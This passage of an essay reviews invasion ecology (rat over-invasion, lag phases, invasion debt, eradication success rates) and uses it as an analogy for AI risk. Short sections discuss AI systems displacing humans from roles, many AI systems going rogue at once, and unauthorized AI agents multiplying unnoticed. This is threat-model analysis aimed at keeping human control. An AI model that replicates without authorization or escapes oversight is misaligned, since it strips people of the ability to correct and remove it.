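Grazing is another possible cause of native plant decline. Gonzales and Arcese (2008) compared the effects of grazing with those of competition for light and water in oak meadows where deer and other hoofed animals were abundant. They concluded that grazing held native plants back more than competition did. Removing only the introduced grasses there would leave the larger problem in place.

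Invaders can reduce the number of plant species in a plot without killing established plants, which may live out their normal lifespans but have no successors. Yurkonis, Meiners and Wacholder (2005) found that invaded plots lost diversity mainly because fewer new species colonized them. Local extinction also became more likely for some resident species, but this accounted for less of the loss.

### Rats and the advantage of arriving first

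Polynesians introduced the Pacific rat to Pacific islands, and Europeans later brought the larger ship rat and Norway rat. When one invasive species displaces another that arrived earlier, ecologists call it over-invasion.

Russell, Sataruddin and Heard (2014), in *Over-invasion by functionally equivalent invasive species*, modelled competition between two similar invaders. Whether the newcomer won depended on the resident's advantage from arriving first and on how many newcomers arrived. A weaker species could repel a stronger one if it was already established, and it could sometimes succeed when both arrived together. This resembles the yeast experiments, in which early arrival sometimes protected a strain from a better competitor. Russell and colleagues found support for the model in the history of islands where European rats replaced Pacific rats, but historical records cannot isolate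 the effect of numbers as an experiment could.

Pacific rats had lived on Honuea, a small island in a French Polynesian atoll, for at least a century before ship rats arrived, according to *Invasive rat interactions and over-invasion on a coral atoll* (2015). Researchers compared them with Pacific rats living without ship rats on a nearby island. Chemical traces of diet showed that both species held the same position in the food chain and that the Pacific rats' position had not changed, according to *Ratas invasoras en una isla coralina*, a summary from the Spanish research institute EBD-CSIC. But the ship rats were larger and more numerous, and they dominated by interfering directly with the Pacific rats. Because there was only one island of each kind, other differences between the islands could explain part of the result.

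Displacement can also occur without exclusion. Norway rats and Pacific rats coexist on Raoul Island, New Zealand, although Harper and Veitch caught Norway rats more often (*Population ecology of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, 2006).

Russell and colleagues warn that removing an established invader can make room for another. If a weaker rat was keeping a stronger one out, eradicating the weaker one could leave the island's birds worse off unless people also prevent the next arrival.

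### Several invaders at once

Ants, squirrels and rats each illustrate displacement by a single abundant species. Evidence about several invaders bears more directly on whether many small effects add up. In 1999, Daniel Simberloff and Betsy Von Holle proposed the idea of invasional meltdown, in which introduced species often help one another, so that each invasion makes further invasions and greater harm more likely. *Do globally increasing invasion rates threaten ecosystem sustainability?* (Ricciardi, 2026) reports many cases of one invader helping another, but few in which this transformed a whole ecosystem.

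One of Ricciardi's examples comes from the Great Lakes of North America:

1. Introduced zebra and quagga mussels filter the water and make it clearer, so more algae grow on the lakebed, especially when the water is warm.
2. In late summer the algae decompose and use up oxygen, which allows the bacteria that cause botulism to grow.
3. Mussels take in the bacteria, and an introduced fish, the round goby, eats the mussels.
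4. Loons and other waterbirds eat the gobies and die.

Repeated outbreaks have killed tens of thousands of birds in this way. The goby eats the mussels, but it makes their combined effect on the birds worse. The same invaders have lived together in European waters for decades without any recorded disaster of this kind, so tests of each species, or even past experience of the whole group, would not have predicted the outbreaks.

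More invaders can also do more harm even if they never affect one another. In 17 large freshwater and marine ecosystems, Ricciardi and a colleague found about one additional high-impact invader for every ten established introduced species. They counted an invader as high-impact if it severely reduced or locally eliminated at least one native population. Ricciardi uses the term "ecological roulette" for the way the chance of getting such an invader rises with the number of introduced species. If each species independently had a 10% chance of being high-impact, ten species would have a 65% chance of including at least one, and twenty would have an 88% chance.

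The relationship is strong, but it could partly reflect research effort, since scientists who study a lake closely will probably find both more invaders and more damage. It also does not show whether several weak competitors can together exclude a resident that none could exclude alone, because a few very harmful species could produce the same pattern while all the others did almost nothing.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give less support to meltdown. Ricciardi cites a 2015 meta-analysis by M. C. Jackson that found mostly antagonistic interactions among invaders, meaning that their effects partly offset one another. Introduced bullfrogs, for example, do less harm to native frogs where introduced crayfish are abundant. Meta-analyses of other environmental pressures also find mostly antagonistic effects. An antagonistic combination can still do more harm than either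 invader alone. For example, two invaders that would each reduce a native population by 30% on their own might reduce it by 45% together.

Ricciardi stresses that in some ecosystems invaders help one another at least as often as they hinder one another. On oceanic islands, the share of bird species that have recently gone extinct rises more than proportionally with the number of introduced predatory mammals. This could be because the predators make one another more dangerous, but the pattern comes from comparing islands that may differ in other ways. Overall, the evidence that risk rises with additional invaders is much stronger than the evidence that invaders generally reinforce one another.

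### How well do residents resist?

Charles Elton argued that communities with many species are hard to invade. Later models supported this, showing that newcomers face stronger competitors, more efficient predators and better-defended prey as species accumulate. Ecologists call this effect biotic resistance. In a 2004 meta-analysis of plant invasions, Jonathan Levine, Peter Adler and Stephanie Yelenik found that competitors, plant-eating animals and greater species diversity in the resident community all substantially reduced how well introduced plants established or grew. They found little evidence that residents repelled invasions completely. More often, residents kept established invaders from becoming abundant.

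This is evidence against assuming that every newcomer displaces residents. An introduced plant can invade a meadow without taking it over, for example if native plants and rabbits keep it to 5% of the area. Which species already live there can also matter more than how many there are. Among ants, resistance to invasion depends mainly on whether a dominant native species is present.

Ricciardi objects that if resistance grew as invaders accumulated, invasions should slow, but large ecosystems have been gaining introduced species at an accelerating rate. A rising number of arrivals could produce this acceleration even if residents resisted most of them. If residents repel nine out of ten species, ten times as many introductions will produce as many invaders as there would have been without resistance. In Ricciardi's own example, the rate of new invasions in the Great Lakes fell by 85% after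 Canada and the United States tightened their rules on ships' ballast water in 2006 and 2008, which suggests that the supply of new species has a large effect. Resistance by residents and limits on introductions therefore complement each other, since each leaves fewer invaders for the other to stop.

### Does competition cause extinction?

Mark Davis argued in *Biotic Globalization* (2003) that introduced predators and diseases have caused many extinctions, but that surprisingly few can be attributed to competition from introduced species. In *Species invasions and extinction* (2008), Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reached a similar conclusion about islands. New Zealand had roughly 2,000 native plant species and has gained about as many introduced ones that grow wild, but it has lost only three of its native species.

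Ship rats can likewise be far more destructive as predators than as competitors. They compete with Pacific rats, yet the two can sometimes live on the same island, at least for a time. By contrast, Towns describes a ship rat invasion off New Zealand that devastated populations of invertebrates, birds and bats. A predator can keep hunting a rare species while it lives on common ones, and a virus can similarly persist in grey squirrels while red squirrels disappear. A competitor usually leaves some refuge, such as a habitat or food that it uses poorly, as Chesson's account of niche overlap also implies.

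One of the two main replies to this argument is that competition may cause extinctions too slowly for them to have happened yet, a possibility that Davis, Sax and Gaines all raised. Long-lived plants can survive for decades after they stop producing enough offspring to replace themselves, so today's count of extinctions may be too low. The other reply is that competition can eliminate a species from a reserve or a valley without adding to the global list of extinct species. Native ants, for example, disappear from land that Argentine ants occupy, even if the same species survive elsewhere.

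Displaced species more often lose dominance than disappear. *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus* puts the remaining red squirrel population of the United Kingdom at about 160,000, with three-quarters in Scotland. The species survives but is gone from most of England and Wales. The oak meadows also still contain many native species, but these make up only 10–20% of the plant material.

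### From lost dominance to lost control

Competition rarely causes extinction, which is a reason to doubt that AI systems would eliminate humanity just by competing with it for resources. It is less reassuring about human control, which people could lose while remaining numerous and well fed. However, people who make only a tenth of society's decisions might still have the authority to take back the rest, unlike native plants that cover only a tenth of a meadow.

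That authority is useful only if people can fill the roles again. In the oak meadows, removing the grasses did not restore the native plants, partly because there was too little native seed. If a country stopped training judges, engineers and tax officials because AI systems did their work, it might have nobody to replace those systems if it switched them off. People could lose these roles without anyone being dismissed if AI systems filled each vacancy, as newcomers did in the plots that Yurkonis and colleagues studied. Tracking the share of vacancies that go to people would reveal this earlier than counting the people still employed.

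The rat studies also suggest that removing one misaligned AI system from a role may let another AI system take it, unless people limit which systems can replace it or are ready to do the work themselves.

Grey squirrels displaced a resident species across most of a country without cooperating, while the ants suggest that cooperation could make AI systems considerably more dangerous as competitors. Both cases involve many individuals of one kind, so they are closer to a million copies of one model than to a varied collection of weak systems. For varied systems, the field evidence mainly supports Ricciardi's roulette: the more kinds people introduce, the greater the chance that at least one will do serious harm. The competition equations also allow many weak kinds to displace people together, but it is much less certain that this could happen.

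## Long-term records of arrivals and lag phases

An introduced tree can stand in gardens for more than a century before its seedlings appear in the wild, far longer than the three years MacDougall and Turkington worked on their meadow plots. Ecologists call the period between a population's arrival and its rapid growth or spread a lag phase. They measure lags using planting lists, settlers' accounts of the birds they released, and the dated specimens in herbaria, which are collections of preserved plants. These records cover far more species and much longer periods than any experiment, but nobody designed them to measure population growth.

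### Trees and shrubs in Brandenburg

Some of the longest lags come from Berlin and Brandenburg, the German state that surrounds the city. Kowarik (1995), in *Sind nichteinheimische Pflanzenarten ein Problem für den Naturschutz?*, counted 210 foreign species of trees, shrubs and woody climbers that had begun to spread there since 1780. For the 184 species whose spread Kowarik could date, it began an average of 147 years after people first planted them. Kowarik and von der Lippe, in *Pathways in Plant Invasions*, give averages of 170 years for trees and 131 for shrubs. Lags varied widely among the 53 species that Brändle and Brandl (2012) analysed in *The time lag between introduction and escape from cultivation*. The black cherry escaped after 29 years and the peach after 415.

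Kowarik's lag ends when the species first grows wild. According to Brändle and Brandl, most researchers measure the lag from about that point until rapid spread begins. The two periods can differ greatly for the same species. The black cherry escaped early, but its many invasions followed large-scale planting by foresters in the nineteenth century and other widespread uses in the twentieth. Brändle and Brandl found no relationship between how quickly a species escaped and how widespread it is in Germany today.

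The average of 147 years covers only species that escaped. Most of the roughly 3,150 foreign woody species grown in Germany had not spread in the region, so the average does not mean that a typical garden tree will escape after about 150 years. It also leaves out species that will escape in the future, such as a tree first planted 100 years ago that will escape after 150.

### How steady growth can look like a lag

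A population can seem dormant and then seem to grow suddenly, even if its growth rate never changes. For example, a population that starts with one individual and doubles every five years takes 50 years to reach 1,024. If nobody notices it until it exceeds 1,000, it goes unnoticed for those 50 years, then grows to about a million over the next 50.

The next table compares this population with one that really is held back, which stays at 32 individuals for 25 years and then doubles every five years.

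| Year | Steady doubling | Held back until year 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 |
| 10 | 4 | 32 |
| 20 | 16 | 32 |
| 30 | 64 | 64 |
| 40 | 256 | 256 |
| 50 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 60 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

An observer who can detect only populations above 1,000 would record the same history for both. The observer could tell them apart only with a detection limit below 32, but lowering the limit from 1,000 to 100 would still give about 17 more years of warning for either population.

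Ecologists disagree about whether to call the first case a lag. Crooks (2005), in *Lag times and exotic species*, calls it an expected, "inherent" lag and contrasts it with prolonged lags that end when the invader or its environment changes. Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens, in *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases*, use the word only when the growth rate itself changes. Their usage helps more in working out causes, because steady growth needs no special explanation.

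Changes in search effort can also mislead observers. If botanists collect ten times as many plants as their predecessors did, a species that has not spread will appear in ten times as many records. People also search harder for a weed once they recognize it as a threat. Late discovery, by contrast, makes lags look too short. The first South African herbarium specimen of one invasive grass dates from 1952, but farmers had known the plant since before 1930.

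### Testing for a change in growth rate

On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same distance, growth at a constant percentage rate is a straight line, and a true lag is a flat stretch followed by a bend. Researchers can test for the bend statistically, but they need data from the early years, when records are sparsest.

Aikio, Duncan and Hulme (2010) developed such a test in *Lag-phases in alien plant invasions* and applied it to 105 weeds in New Zealand. They calculated a running total of herbarium specimens for each species, adjusted for changes in collecting effort, and tested whether two phases described it better than one. Nearly all the species had a lag. The average was 20–30 years, and 4% of the species had lags of more than 40 years. The longest was 97 years, for Scotch broom, according to Enviweb's *New method estimates time lag in spread of invasive species*.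 Lags may be shorter than in Germany partly because most of the New Zealand weeds are not woody, and partly because European settlers brought many of them only in the past 150 years.

Hyndman and colleagues objected that a running total carries each year's errors into the next, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The models also assumed that botanists would suddenly collect many more specimens as soon as a lag ended, although a plant that has only just begun to spread faster is still rare. Hyndman and colleagues therefore modelled the number of specimens collected each year, with an expected value of

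N(t) × exp(f(t)).

N(t) is the number of specimens of all alien plants collected in year t, and exp(f(t)) is the share from the species being studied. A species has a lag if its share stays flat for a time and then rises.

With this method, lags appeared in only 28% of the New Zealand records, down from at least 95%. In records from the Midwest of the United States, which Larkin (2012) had analysed with the earlier method, the share fell from 77% to 40%. When Hyndman and colleagues counted years without any specimens as missing data instead of as evidence of rarity, the shares fell further, to 12% in New Zealand and 25% in the Midwest. For example, a pasture grass on New Zealand's South Island seemed to have a lag of about 92 years, but botanists had collected no specimens of it for more than 60 of those years. With the empty years excluded, there was no significant lag.

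A statistically significant result can still be wrong. A record of 603 specimens of a seashore plant in Australia showed a significant lag of 52 years, but during those years botanists were finding the plant in Western Australia, South Australia and Victoria, so it was already spreading across the continent. The method can also miss short lags, and it classes a species whose share never rises as having no lag, even though the species may still be in one.

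Robeck, Essl and colleagues (2024), in *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*, applied the improved method to 5,711 records, each covering one plant species in one of nine regions. They found lags in 35% of the records, lasting about 40 years on average. The longest was 320 years, for the sycamore in the United Kingdom, where the first record dates from 1613. The share of records with a lag ranged from about 24% on New Zealand's North Island to 40% in the United States.

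Robeck and colleagues could compare 1,292 species across two or more regions. Of these, 12% had a lag everywhere, 30% had none anywhere, and 58% had a lag in some regions but not in others. For most species, whether a lag occurs depends on where they arrive, so rapid spread in one country does not rule out a delay in another.

Lag phases also occur in animals. Aagaard and Lockwood (2013), in *Exotic birds show lags in population growth*, found them in 15 of 17 introduced bird species in Hawaii. That share might be lower under a stricter test, since Hyndman and colleagues criticize a later version of the work for not allowing enough for random variation in the counts.

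| Source | Populations | Share with a lag | Length of lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowarik | Woody plants, Berlin and Brandenburg | Not measured; includes only species that escaped | Mean 147 years |
| Aikio and colleagues | Weeds, New Zealand | Nearly all | Mean 20–30 years |
| Hyndman and colleagues | The same New Zealand data | 28% | Mean 25 years |
| Hyndman and colleagues | Plants, US Midwest | 40% | Mean 33 years |
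| Robeck and colleagues | Plants, nine regions | 35% | Mean about 40 years |
| Aagaard and Lockwood | Birds, Hawaii | 88% | Mean 17 years |

### What holds a population back

True lags have several possible causes, and Hyndman and colleagues note that direct evidence linking a particular lag to a particular cause is rare.

Some species grow slowly at first. Long-lived trees such as the Norway maple, which Webster (2008) describes in *Fast versus slow invasions*, can take a long time to establish before anyone sees how much they could change a forest. But slow reproduction does not seem to explain most of the variation in Brandenburg. After Brändle and Brandl accounted for when each species arrived, trees took no longer to escape than shrubs.

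An Allee effect, such as a shortage of mates, could also delay growth. A strong Allee effect would normally kill off a small population, but gardeners can keep the plants going indefinitely by replanting them. Robeck and colleagues found that annual plants that can fertilize themselves were less likely to have a lag. An Allee effect would produce this pattern because these plants can set seed without a mate, but they may also differ from other plants in ways that explain it.

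A species may need time to adapt to its new home. Brändle and Brandl found that plants with extra sets of chromosomes tended to escape sooner, and suggested that the additional genetic material helps a species evolve. The correlation was moderate (−0.39), and such plants also tend to tolerate a wider range of conditions, so they may have had less need to adapt.

Other lags end when a species gains something it had lacked and needed to spread. Hyndman and colleagues cite a 2012 paper in which Magdalena Lenda and colleagues attribute the spread of a foreign walnut in Europe to an increase in an animal that disperses its seeds, combined with the abandonment of farmland, which gave the walnut open ground.

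A lag may also occur because a population first arrived in an unsuitable climate. Robeck and colleagues compared the climates in which botanists found 553 species during and after their lags. In 81% of cases, the average climate had shifted significantly, usually towards colder places. Any spreading plant reaches new climates, so the researchers also compared earlier and later records of 1,849 species without lags. The shifts were smaller in these species, which suggests that some lags ended when seeds reached a more suitable climate. However, there are few early specimens, and they may not accurately show where a plant was living. Robeck and colleagues do not rule this out as an explanation.

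Finally, the environment may change. Many of Berlin's foreign trees and shrubs first grew wild in the second half of the twentieth century, some long after people had planted them. Kowarik attributes this partly to wartime destruction, which left large areas with few competing plants, and partly to a warming climate.

The Berlin record suggests another reason why AI systems might go rogue separately but at about the same time, as Carlsmith's argument requires. Dozens of tree and shrub species, planted in different decades, started spreading in the same period because the city had changed. A shared change in conditions could similarly lead many unrelated AI systems to go rogue at once, even if they had no common flaw and no contact with one another.

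### Bird releases and the effect of numbers

The models of establishment predict that larger and more frequent introductions succeed more often. Historical releases of birds can test this prediction, especially in New Zealand, which has records of founding populations that are often unavailable elsewhere. *Correlates of Introduction Success in Exotic New Zealand Birds* (Veltman, Nee and Crawley, 1996) used these records and found, as did several later studies, that settlers had released the successful species in larger numbers and on more occasions than the species that failed.

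Moulton (2014) asks whether releasing more birds helped a species succeed, or whether people released more of the species that had already established themselves. Suppose settlers release 20 birds of each of two species. One dies out and the settlers give up on it. The other breeds well, so they bring in 200 more to stock other districts. The records then show 220 birds for the success and 20 for the failure, although both species began with the same chance of surviving. Settlers did release more birds of many species after they were established. The bias can also run the other way if people keep releasing a species because it keeps failing.

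Researchers dispute the records. Some lists counted the nightingale as a failed introduction to New Zealand, although all but one of the birds died on the voyage and the last died soon after landing. Critics of the earlier studies compiled their own figures, but Pipek (2015) found that most of those figures were wrong because the critics had not used all the available historical documents.

People also choose which species to release, and they may favor the qualities that help a species survive. Colautti (2003), in *Propagule pressure*, calls such non-random differences in effort "propagule biases". In 1787, a plantation near Berlin listed about 500 foreign woody species, and only those that people later planted in large quantities, including the black locust and the Douglas fir, became important invaders. Foresters presumably planted these species widely because they grew well in German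 conditions, which would have helped them spread even without large plantings.

*Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined results for invertebrates, plants and vertebrates and found a consistent positive link between the number of individuals introduced and the chance of establishment. It concluded that no other proposed factor has such universal support. The effect also appears in experiments where researchers decide how many individuals to release, so reverse causation and choice of species cannot explain all of it. Those two biases may still exaggerate its size in historical records.

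Whether an introduced species establishes depends on more than the number of animals released. When people released equal numbers of birds and hoofed mammals in New Zealand, the mammals were much more likely to succeed, according to *Propagule size and the relative success of exotic ungulate and bird introductions* (2001). Some species have established from a handful of individuals. Cassey and colleagues therefore recommend reducing introductions to single figures or zero, whatever the species.

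### Invasion debt

If species often take decades to spread, some future invaders have already arrived. Ecologists call these delayed invasions an invasion debt. *Socioeconomic legacy yields an invasion debt* (Essl et al., 2011) provides evidence for it: the number of alien species now established in European countries correlated more closely with economic indicators from 1900 than with those from 2000. Trade in 1900 brought in species that took most of a century to establish, and the effects of recent trade may take as long to appear.

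Kowarik warned, for example, that it might be only a matter of time before the empress tree, an ornamental from East Asia, spread in Berlin. Kowarik added in a footnote that someone had found the first wild one on 7 October 1995, growing by the wall of a house in the city centre.

Spread takes a long time even after it begins. UFZ, a German environmental research centre, reports estimates that an alien plant needs roughly 140–170 years to reach its full distribution in Germany or the Czech Republic, and 180–350 years in Britain, depending on the statistical method. In another study UFZ (2015) described, the time since a plant's arrival affected invasion about three times as strongly as the number of plants people cultivated.

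Future delays may be shorter than past ones. *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations* analyses delays with a hazard function, the chance that a species establishes in the coming year if it has not yet done so. More gardening raises this chance because people plant each species in more places. Delays should therefore become shorter and less varied over time, and the paper found this pattern in historical data.

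An invasion debt is hard to distinguish from successful resistance. Introduced plants are still uncommon in many temperate forests, and *Ancient and recent alien species in temperate forests* (2012) considers whether this is because forests keep them out or because invasion there is especially slow. Both explanations predict the same observations today. Not every system carries a debt of many decades. New invasions of the Great Lakes fell sharply after the ballast rules tightened, which would have been unlikely if most of the invaders had already been there since the early twentieth century.

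### The tens rule and the missing failures

The ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter popularized the tens rule in 1996. It holds that about one in ten imported species appears in the wild, one in ten of those becomes established, and one in ten established species becomes a pest. They meant "one in ten" loosely, as anything from 5% to 20%.

For the 3,150 woody species in German cultivation, the rule predicts about 315 in the wild, 32 established and three pests. Kowarik found 210 that had begun to spread in Berlin and Brandenburg, estimated that at least 64 had established, and named three that conservationists considered a problem there. The number of pests matches the prediction, but about 30% of the species in the wild had established, three times the share the rule predicts. The count of 210 covers only a small part of Germany, so the national total is probably higher.

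The second step of the rule varies even more in other records:

| Alien plants found in the wild | Number of species | Share established |
|---|---|---|
| Woody plants, Berlin | 182 | 31% |
| Czech Republic, arrived after 1500 | 1,046 | 22% |
| Czech Republic, arrived before 1500 | 332 | 78% |
| Montpellier, France, brought deliberately | 148 | 41% |
| Montpellier, France, brought with wool | 526 | 4% |

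The Montpellier figures, from a 1912 catalogue, show how much the route of introduction matters. Seeds that arrived in imported wool came from plants nobody had chosen for the French climate, whereas gardeners and farmers selected the plants they introduced and often tended them. Averaging the two groups gives a figure near the rule's 10%, which describes neither group well. The share can also rise over time as species' lag phases end.

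The 78% for early Czech arrivals probably reflects survivorship bias. A weed that reached Bohemia with Roman-era grain and died out after 20 years would rarely have left a trace, so the list consists mostly of successes. Botanists recorded many later arrivals even if they soon vanished. The older species have also had more time to establish, which accounts for some of the difference.

In *Colonization pressure*, Blackburn, Cassey and Duncan (2020) argue that ecologists cannot explain why some places have more alien species than others without knowing how many species people introduced there. An island where 50 of 100 introduced species became established is far easier to invade than one where 50 of 5,000 did, but a list of established species would show 50 for each. Lag studies have a similar gap. Robeck and colleagues included only established plants with at least 15 specimens, which excluded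 failed introductions and species still too rare to have that many.

A survey can also count a population as a success shortly before it collapses. *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds* cites introduced populations that crashed long after they seemed secure.

### What a quiet period tells an observer

Fifty years without a sighting limits how fast a population can have grown. If it started with one individual and people would have noticed 1,000, its average doubling time must have been at least five years. If it started with 100, the minimum is about 15 years. An observer who knows neither the number of arrivals nor the detection limit can conclude very little.

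A species that has gone a long time without spreading is also less likely to ever spread. Suppose that one introduced species in ten eventually spreads, and that half of those take more than a century. If a species has not spread after a century, the chance that it ever will has fallen from 10% to about 5%. But among 3,000 species with a quiet first century, about 160 would still spread, and no one could tell from that quiet century which ones.

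These estimates assume that conditions stay the same. Crooks warns that long periods of consistent behaviour can be a poor guide to an invader's future, and recommends treating any invader as potentially harmful. Little about Berlin's trees before the war indicated how they would respond to a city full of cleared ground.

People also cannot rely on a lag to give them time to respond, because about two-thirds of the plant records in the largest analysis showed no lag. According to Osunkoya (2021), an invader is easiest to control while its population is small, which is also when people are least likely to notice it.

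AI agents could multiply far faster than trees, so the quiet period might last months instead of decades. If unauthorized agents increased by 10% a week, they would take about 73 weeks to grow from one to 1,000. A team that first noticed them at that point would have about seven weeks before their number doubled. If a shared flaw released 300 copies in one week, they would reach 1,000 in about 13 weeks at the same growth rate.

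## Records of eradication and containment

If people could always remove the AI systems that displaced them, the loss of control would not be permanent. Pest agencies and conservationists have tried more than two thousand times to eradicate introduced species, which cannot plan resistance. Across large collections of these attempts, the success rate ranges from about half to nearly nine-tenths, depending on the species, where it lived and how researchers counted the results.

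### Californian weeds

California's agriculture department tries to eradicate dangerous weeds before they become widespread. Its crews spray, dig up or plough under the plants, then return for years to look for seedlings. They declare success after three years in a row without finding a plant. Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn analysed 53 of these infestations, of 18 species, in *Turning the tide*, a conference volume edited by Veitch and Clout (2002).

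| Area to be searched | Eradicated | Still under way | Mean work hours, eradicated | Mean work hours so far, still under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 13 | 2 | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1–1 hectare | 3 | 4 | 180 | 277 |
| 1–100 hectares | 5 | 9 | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101–1,000 hectares | 3 | 10 | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 0 | 4 | – | 42,751 |

At Rejmánek and Pitcairn's estimate of $96 an hour, the average successful eradication cost about $6,000 in the smallest size group and $177,000 in the group between 101 and 1,000 hectares. The four largest infestations had cost an average of about $4.1 million each, and crews had eradicated none of them. Rejmánek and Pitcairn conclude that eradication is usually possible below one hectare and very unlikely above 1,000 hectares with realistic resources. EPPO, the plant protection organization for Europe and the Mediterranean, cites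 the same record as evidence that eradication below one hectare is almost always possible, but the record supports this only for the 15 infestations under 0.1 hectares. Crews had eradicated only three of the seven between 0.1 and 1 hectare.

These areas include all the land that crews had to search, but the weeds often covered much less. In each of the three successful eradications over 100 hectares, the weeds covered less than one hectare. No crew in this record eradicated a weed that grew thickly over a large area.

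Crews also worked less intensively on large infestations. Successful projects took 807 hours of work per hectare on infestations of 0.1 to 1 hectare, but only 6 on those of 101 to 1,000 hectares. Rejmánek and Pitcairn therefore think more effort per hectare might eradicate even very large infestations. They cite a campaign in Western Australia against kochia, a weed that had covered 3,277 hectares. In eight years and about 15,500 hours of work, crews cleared it from 98% of the properties where it was known to grow, though plants on the other 2% could still reseed the cleared ones.

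### Insects, plant diseases and island animals

The Californian result on size also holds in a wider set of 136 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases, which Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012) compiled in *When are eradication campaigns successful?* Of these campaigns, 49% succeeded. The researchers tested whether success depended on how soon the campaign began, how far the invader had spread, how much the authorities already knew about it, and whether the site was an island. Only the extent of the infestation had a clear effect. Campaigns across a whole country succeeded 32% of the time. A quick start made no detectable difference, but 74% of the campaigns had started within a year, which left few slow ones for comparison.

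A larger collection of campaigns did show an effect of speed. Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, analysed 173 campaigns, 51% of them successful, with a method that repeatedly splits the data into groups with different success rates. Campaigns against infestations smaller than 4,905 hectares succeeded 67% of the time, against 33% for larger ones. Among the larger ones, campaigns that began within 11 months of the problem being noticed succeeded 47% of the time, against 15% for those that began later. The exact thresholds deserve little weight, because the researchers had no figure for the infested area in 73 of the campaigns, and their model correctly classified only about two-thirds of the campaigns it had not been fitted to, compared with the half expected from random guessing.

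*Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin, Kean and colleagues, 2014) covers 672 programmes against insects and other arthropods in 91 countries. Of these, 395 succeeded, 110 failed, and 167 were still under way or had an unknown outcome. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) has the largest collection, with 1,550 attempts to remove vertebrates from 998 islands, and reports a success rate of 88%. More than half of the attempts were against rats.

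| Source | Target | Attempts in the rate | Success rate | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejmánek and Pitcairn | Weeds, California | 53 | 45% | All the others were still under way |
| Pluess and colleagues, smaller collection | Invertebrates, plants, plant diseases | 136 | 49% | Unfinished campaigns count as failures |
| Pluess and colleagues, larger collection | Invertebrates, plants, plant diseases | 173 | 51% | Unfinished campaigns count as failures |
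| Tobin and colleagues | Arthropods | 505 | 78% | Excludes unfinished and unknown cases |
| Spatz and colleagues | Vertebrates on islands | 1,227 | 88% | Excludes unfinished cases and islands that the species later reinvaded |

Part of the gap comes from these counting rules. If Tobin and colleagues had counted every unresolved programme as a failure, their success rate would be 59%. If Spatz and colleagues had counted the 167 reinvasions as failures, theirs would be 78%.

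The collections also define a single attempt differently. Spatz and colleagues count each species on each island separately, so clearing rats from ten islets adds ten successes. Pluess and colleagues can count a national campaign against a plant disease as one failure even if it clears nine of the country's ten outbreaks.

### Why some species are easier to remove

The sea around an island makes it harder for a species to return, but isolation alone does not make eradication easy. Pluess and colleagues found no advantage for islands in their smaller collection, and they cite a review of 30 weed projects in the Galápagos Islands, of which only four succeeded. All rats eat, and poisoned bait spread by helicopter can reach them anywhere on an island, whereas weeds leave seeds in the soil and crews cannot find or kill them all. Half of the successful rat eradications in Spatz and colleagues'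 data were also on tiny islands, of roughly 10 hectares or less.

Isolation also did not always keep rats out. They reinvaded after 135 of the 680 successful rat eradications in the data, about one in five.

Tobin and colleagues found that the odds of eradicating an arthropod species were about eight times as high if people could detect it easily, usually because a trap baited with a specific scent attracts it. Programmes against flies and moths succeeded about 87% and 86% of the time, compared with 59% for beetles, many of which live hidden inside wood. The species that are easiest to find are often also the easiest to eliminate selectively, because the scent that lures a moth into a trap can also stop it from finding a mate, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from detection and how much from better means of removal.

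Confined spaces also make eradication easier. In Pluess and colleagues' larger collection, 92% of the greenhouse campaigns succeeded. Growers can search a greenhouse completely, and they lose money until the pest is gone.

Better tools can make larger eradications possible. By 2002, New Zealand was removing Norway rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares, more than a thousand times the size of the first islands it had cleared about 40 years earlier. But public opposition can still stop an eradication. Veitch and Clout describe how animal rights campaigners did so in Italy, where the target was a small population of grey squirrels, the species that displaced red squirrels across most of England and Wales. Eradications of island vertebrates also have a somewhat lower success rate where people live, at 82%.

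### Biases in the records

All these rates describe campaigns that somebody chose to start. Agencies tend to attempt eradication where they expect it to work, so an 88% success rate on selected islands does not mean that people could clear 88% of all islands. Spatz and colleagues' rate also leaves out abandoned campaigns.

Failures often go unreported, as Spatz and colleagues and Tobin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose people attempt 100 early eradications and 50 succeed. If the records include every success but only half of the failures, the success rate will appear to be 67%. This probably inflates the apparent success rate of early action in particular, because a few days of unsuccessful weeding leave fewer records than a failed national campaign. Pluess and colleagues mention the opposite possibility, that successes go unnoticed while failures attract publicity.

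Small infestations may also look easier to eradicate than they are because of how researchers measure them. Pluess and colleagues' larger collection records the greatest area that each infestation reached. A campaign that begins with 10 hectares and fails can therefore count as a failure on 10,000 hectares, even though the infestation grew that large because the campaign failed. The Californian study avoids this problem by using the area at the start, and eradication was still much more successful for small infestations.

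Even among small populations, some recorded eradications may be due to chance. Most introduced populations die out without intervention, so some of the small ones that crews treated would have disappeared anyway. Nobody has run the experiment needed to measure this, which would require leaving a random selection of dangerous new weeds untreated.

### Two early eradications

In June 2000, biologists found *Caulerpa taxifolia*, a fast-growing seaweed that people kept in aquariums, in a lagoon north of San Diego. A second population soon turned up in a harbour near Los Angeles. Contractors began work within three weeks, covering each patch with a tarpaulin and putting chlorine underneath. Divers found the last plants in 2002 but kept searching until 2006, when officials declared the seaweed eradicated. The campaign cost more than $7 million.

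The same seaweed had appeared off Monaco in 1984 as a patch of about one square metre. Nobody removed it, and by 2000 it had spread across thousands of hectares of the Mediterranean seabed, although it later retreated from many places. The contrast suggests that early action in California prevented a much larger invasion. But that action did not close the route by which the seaweed arrived, and in 2021 divers found a related species, *Caulerpa prolifera*, in another Californian harbour.

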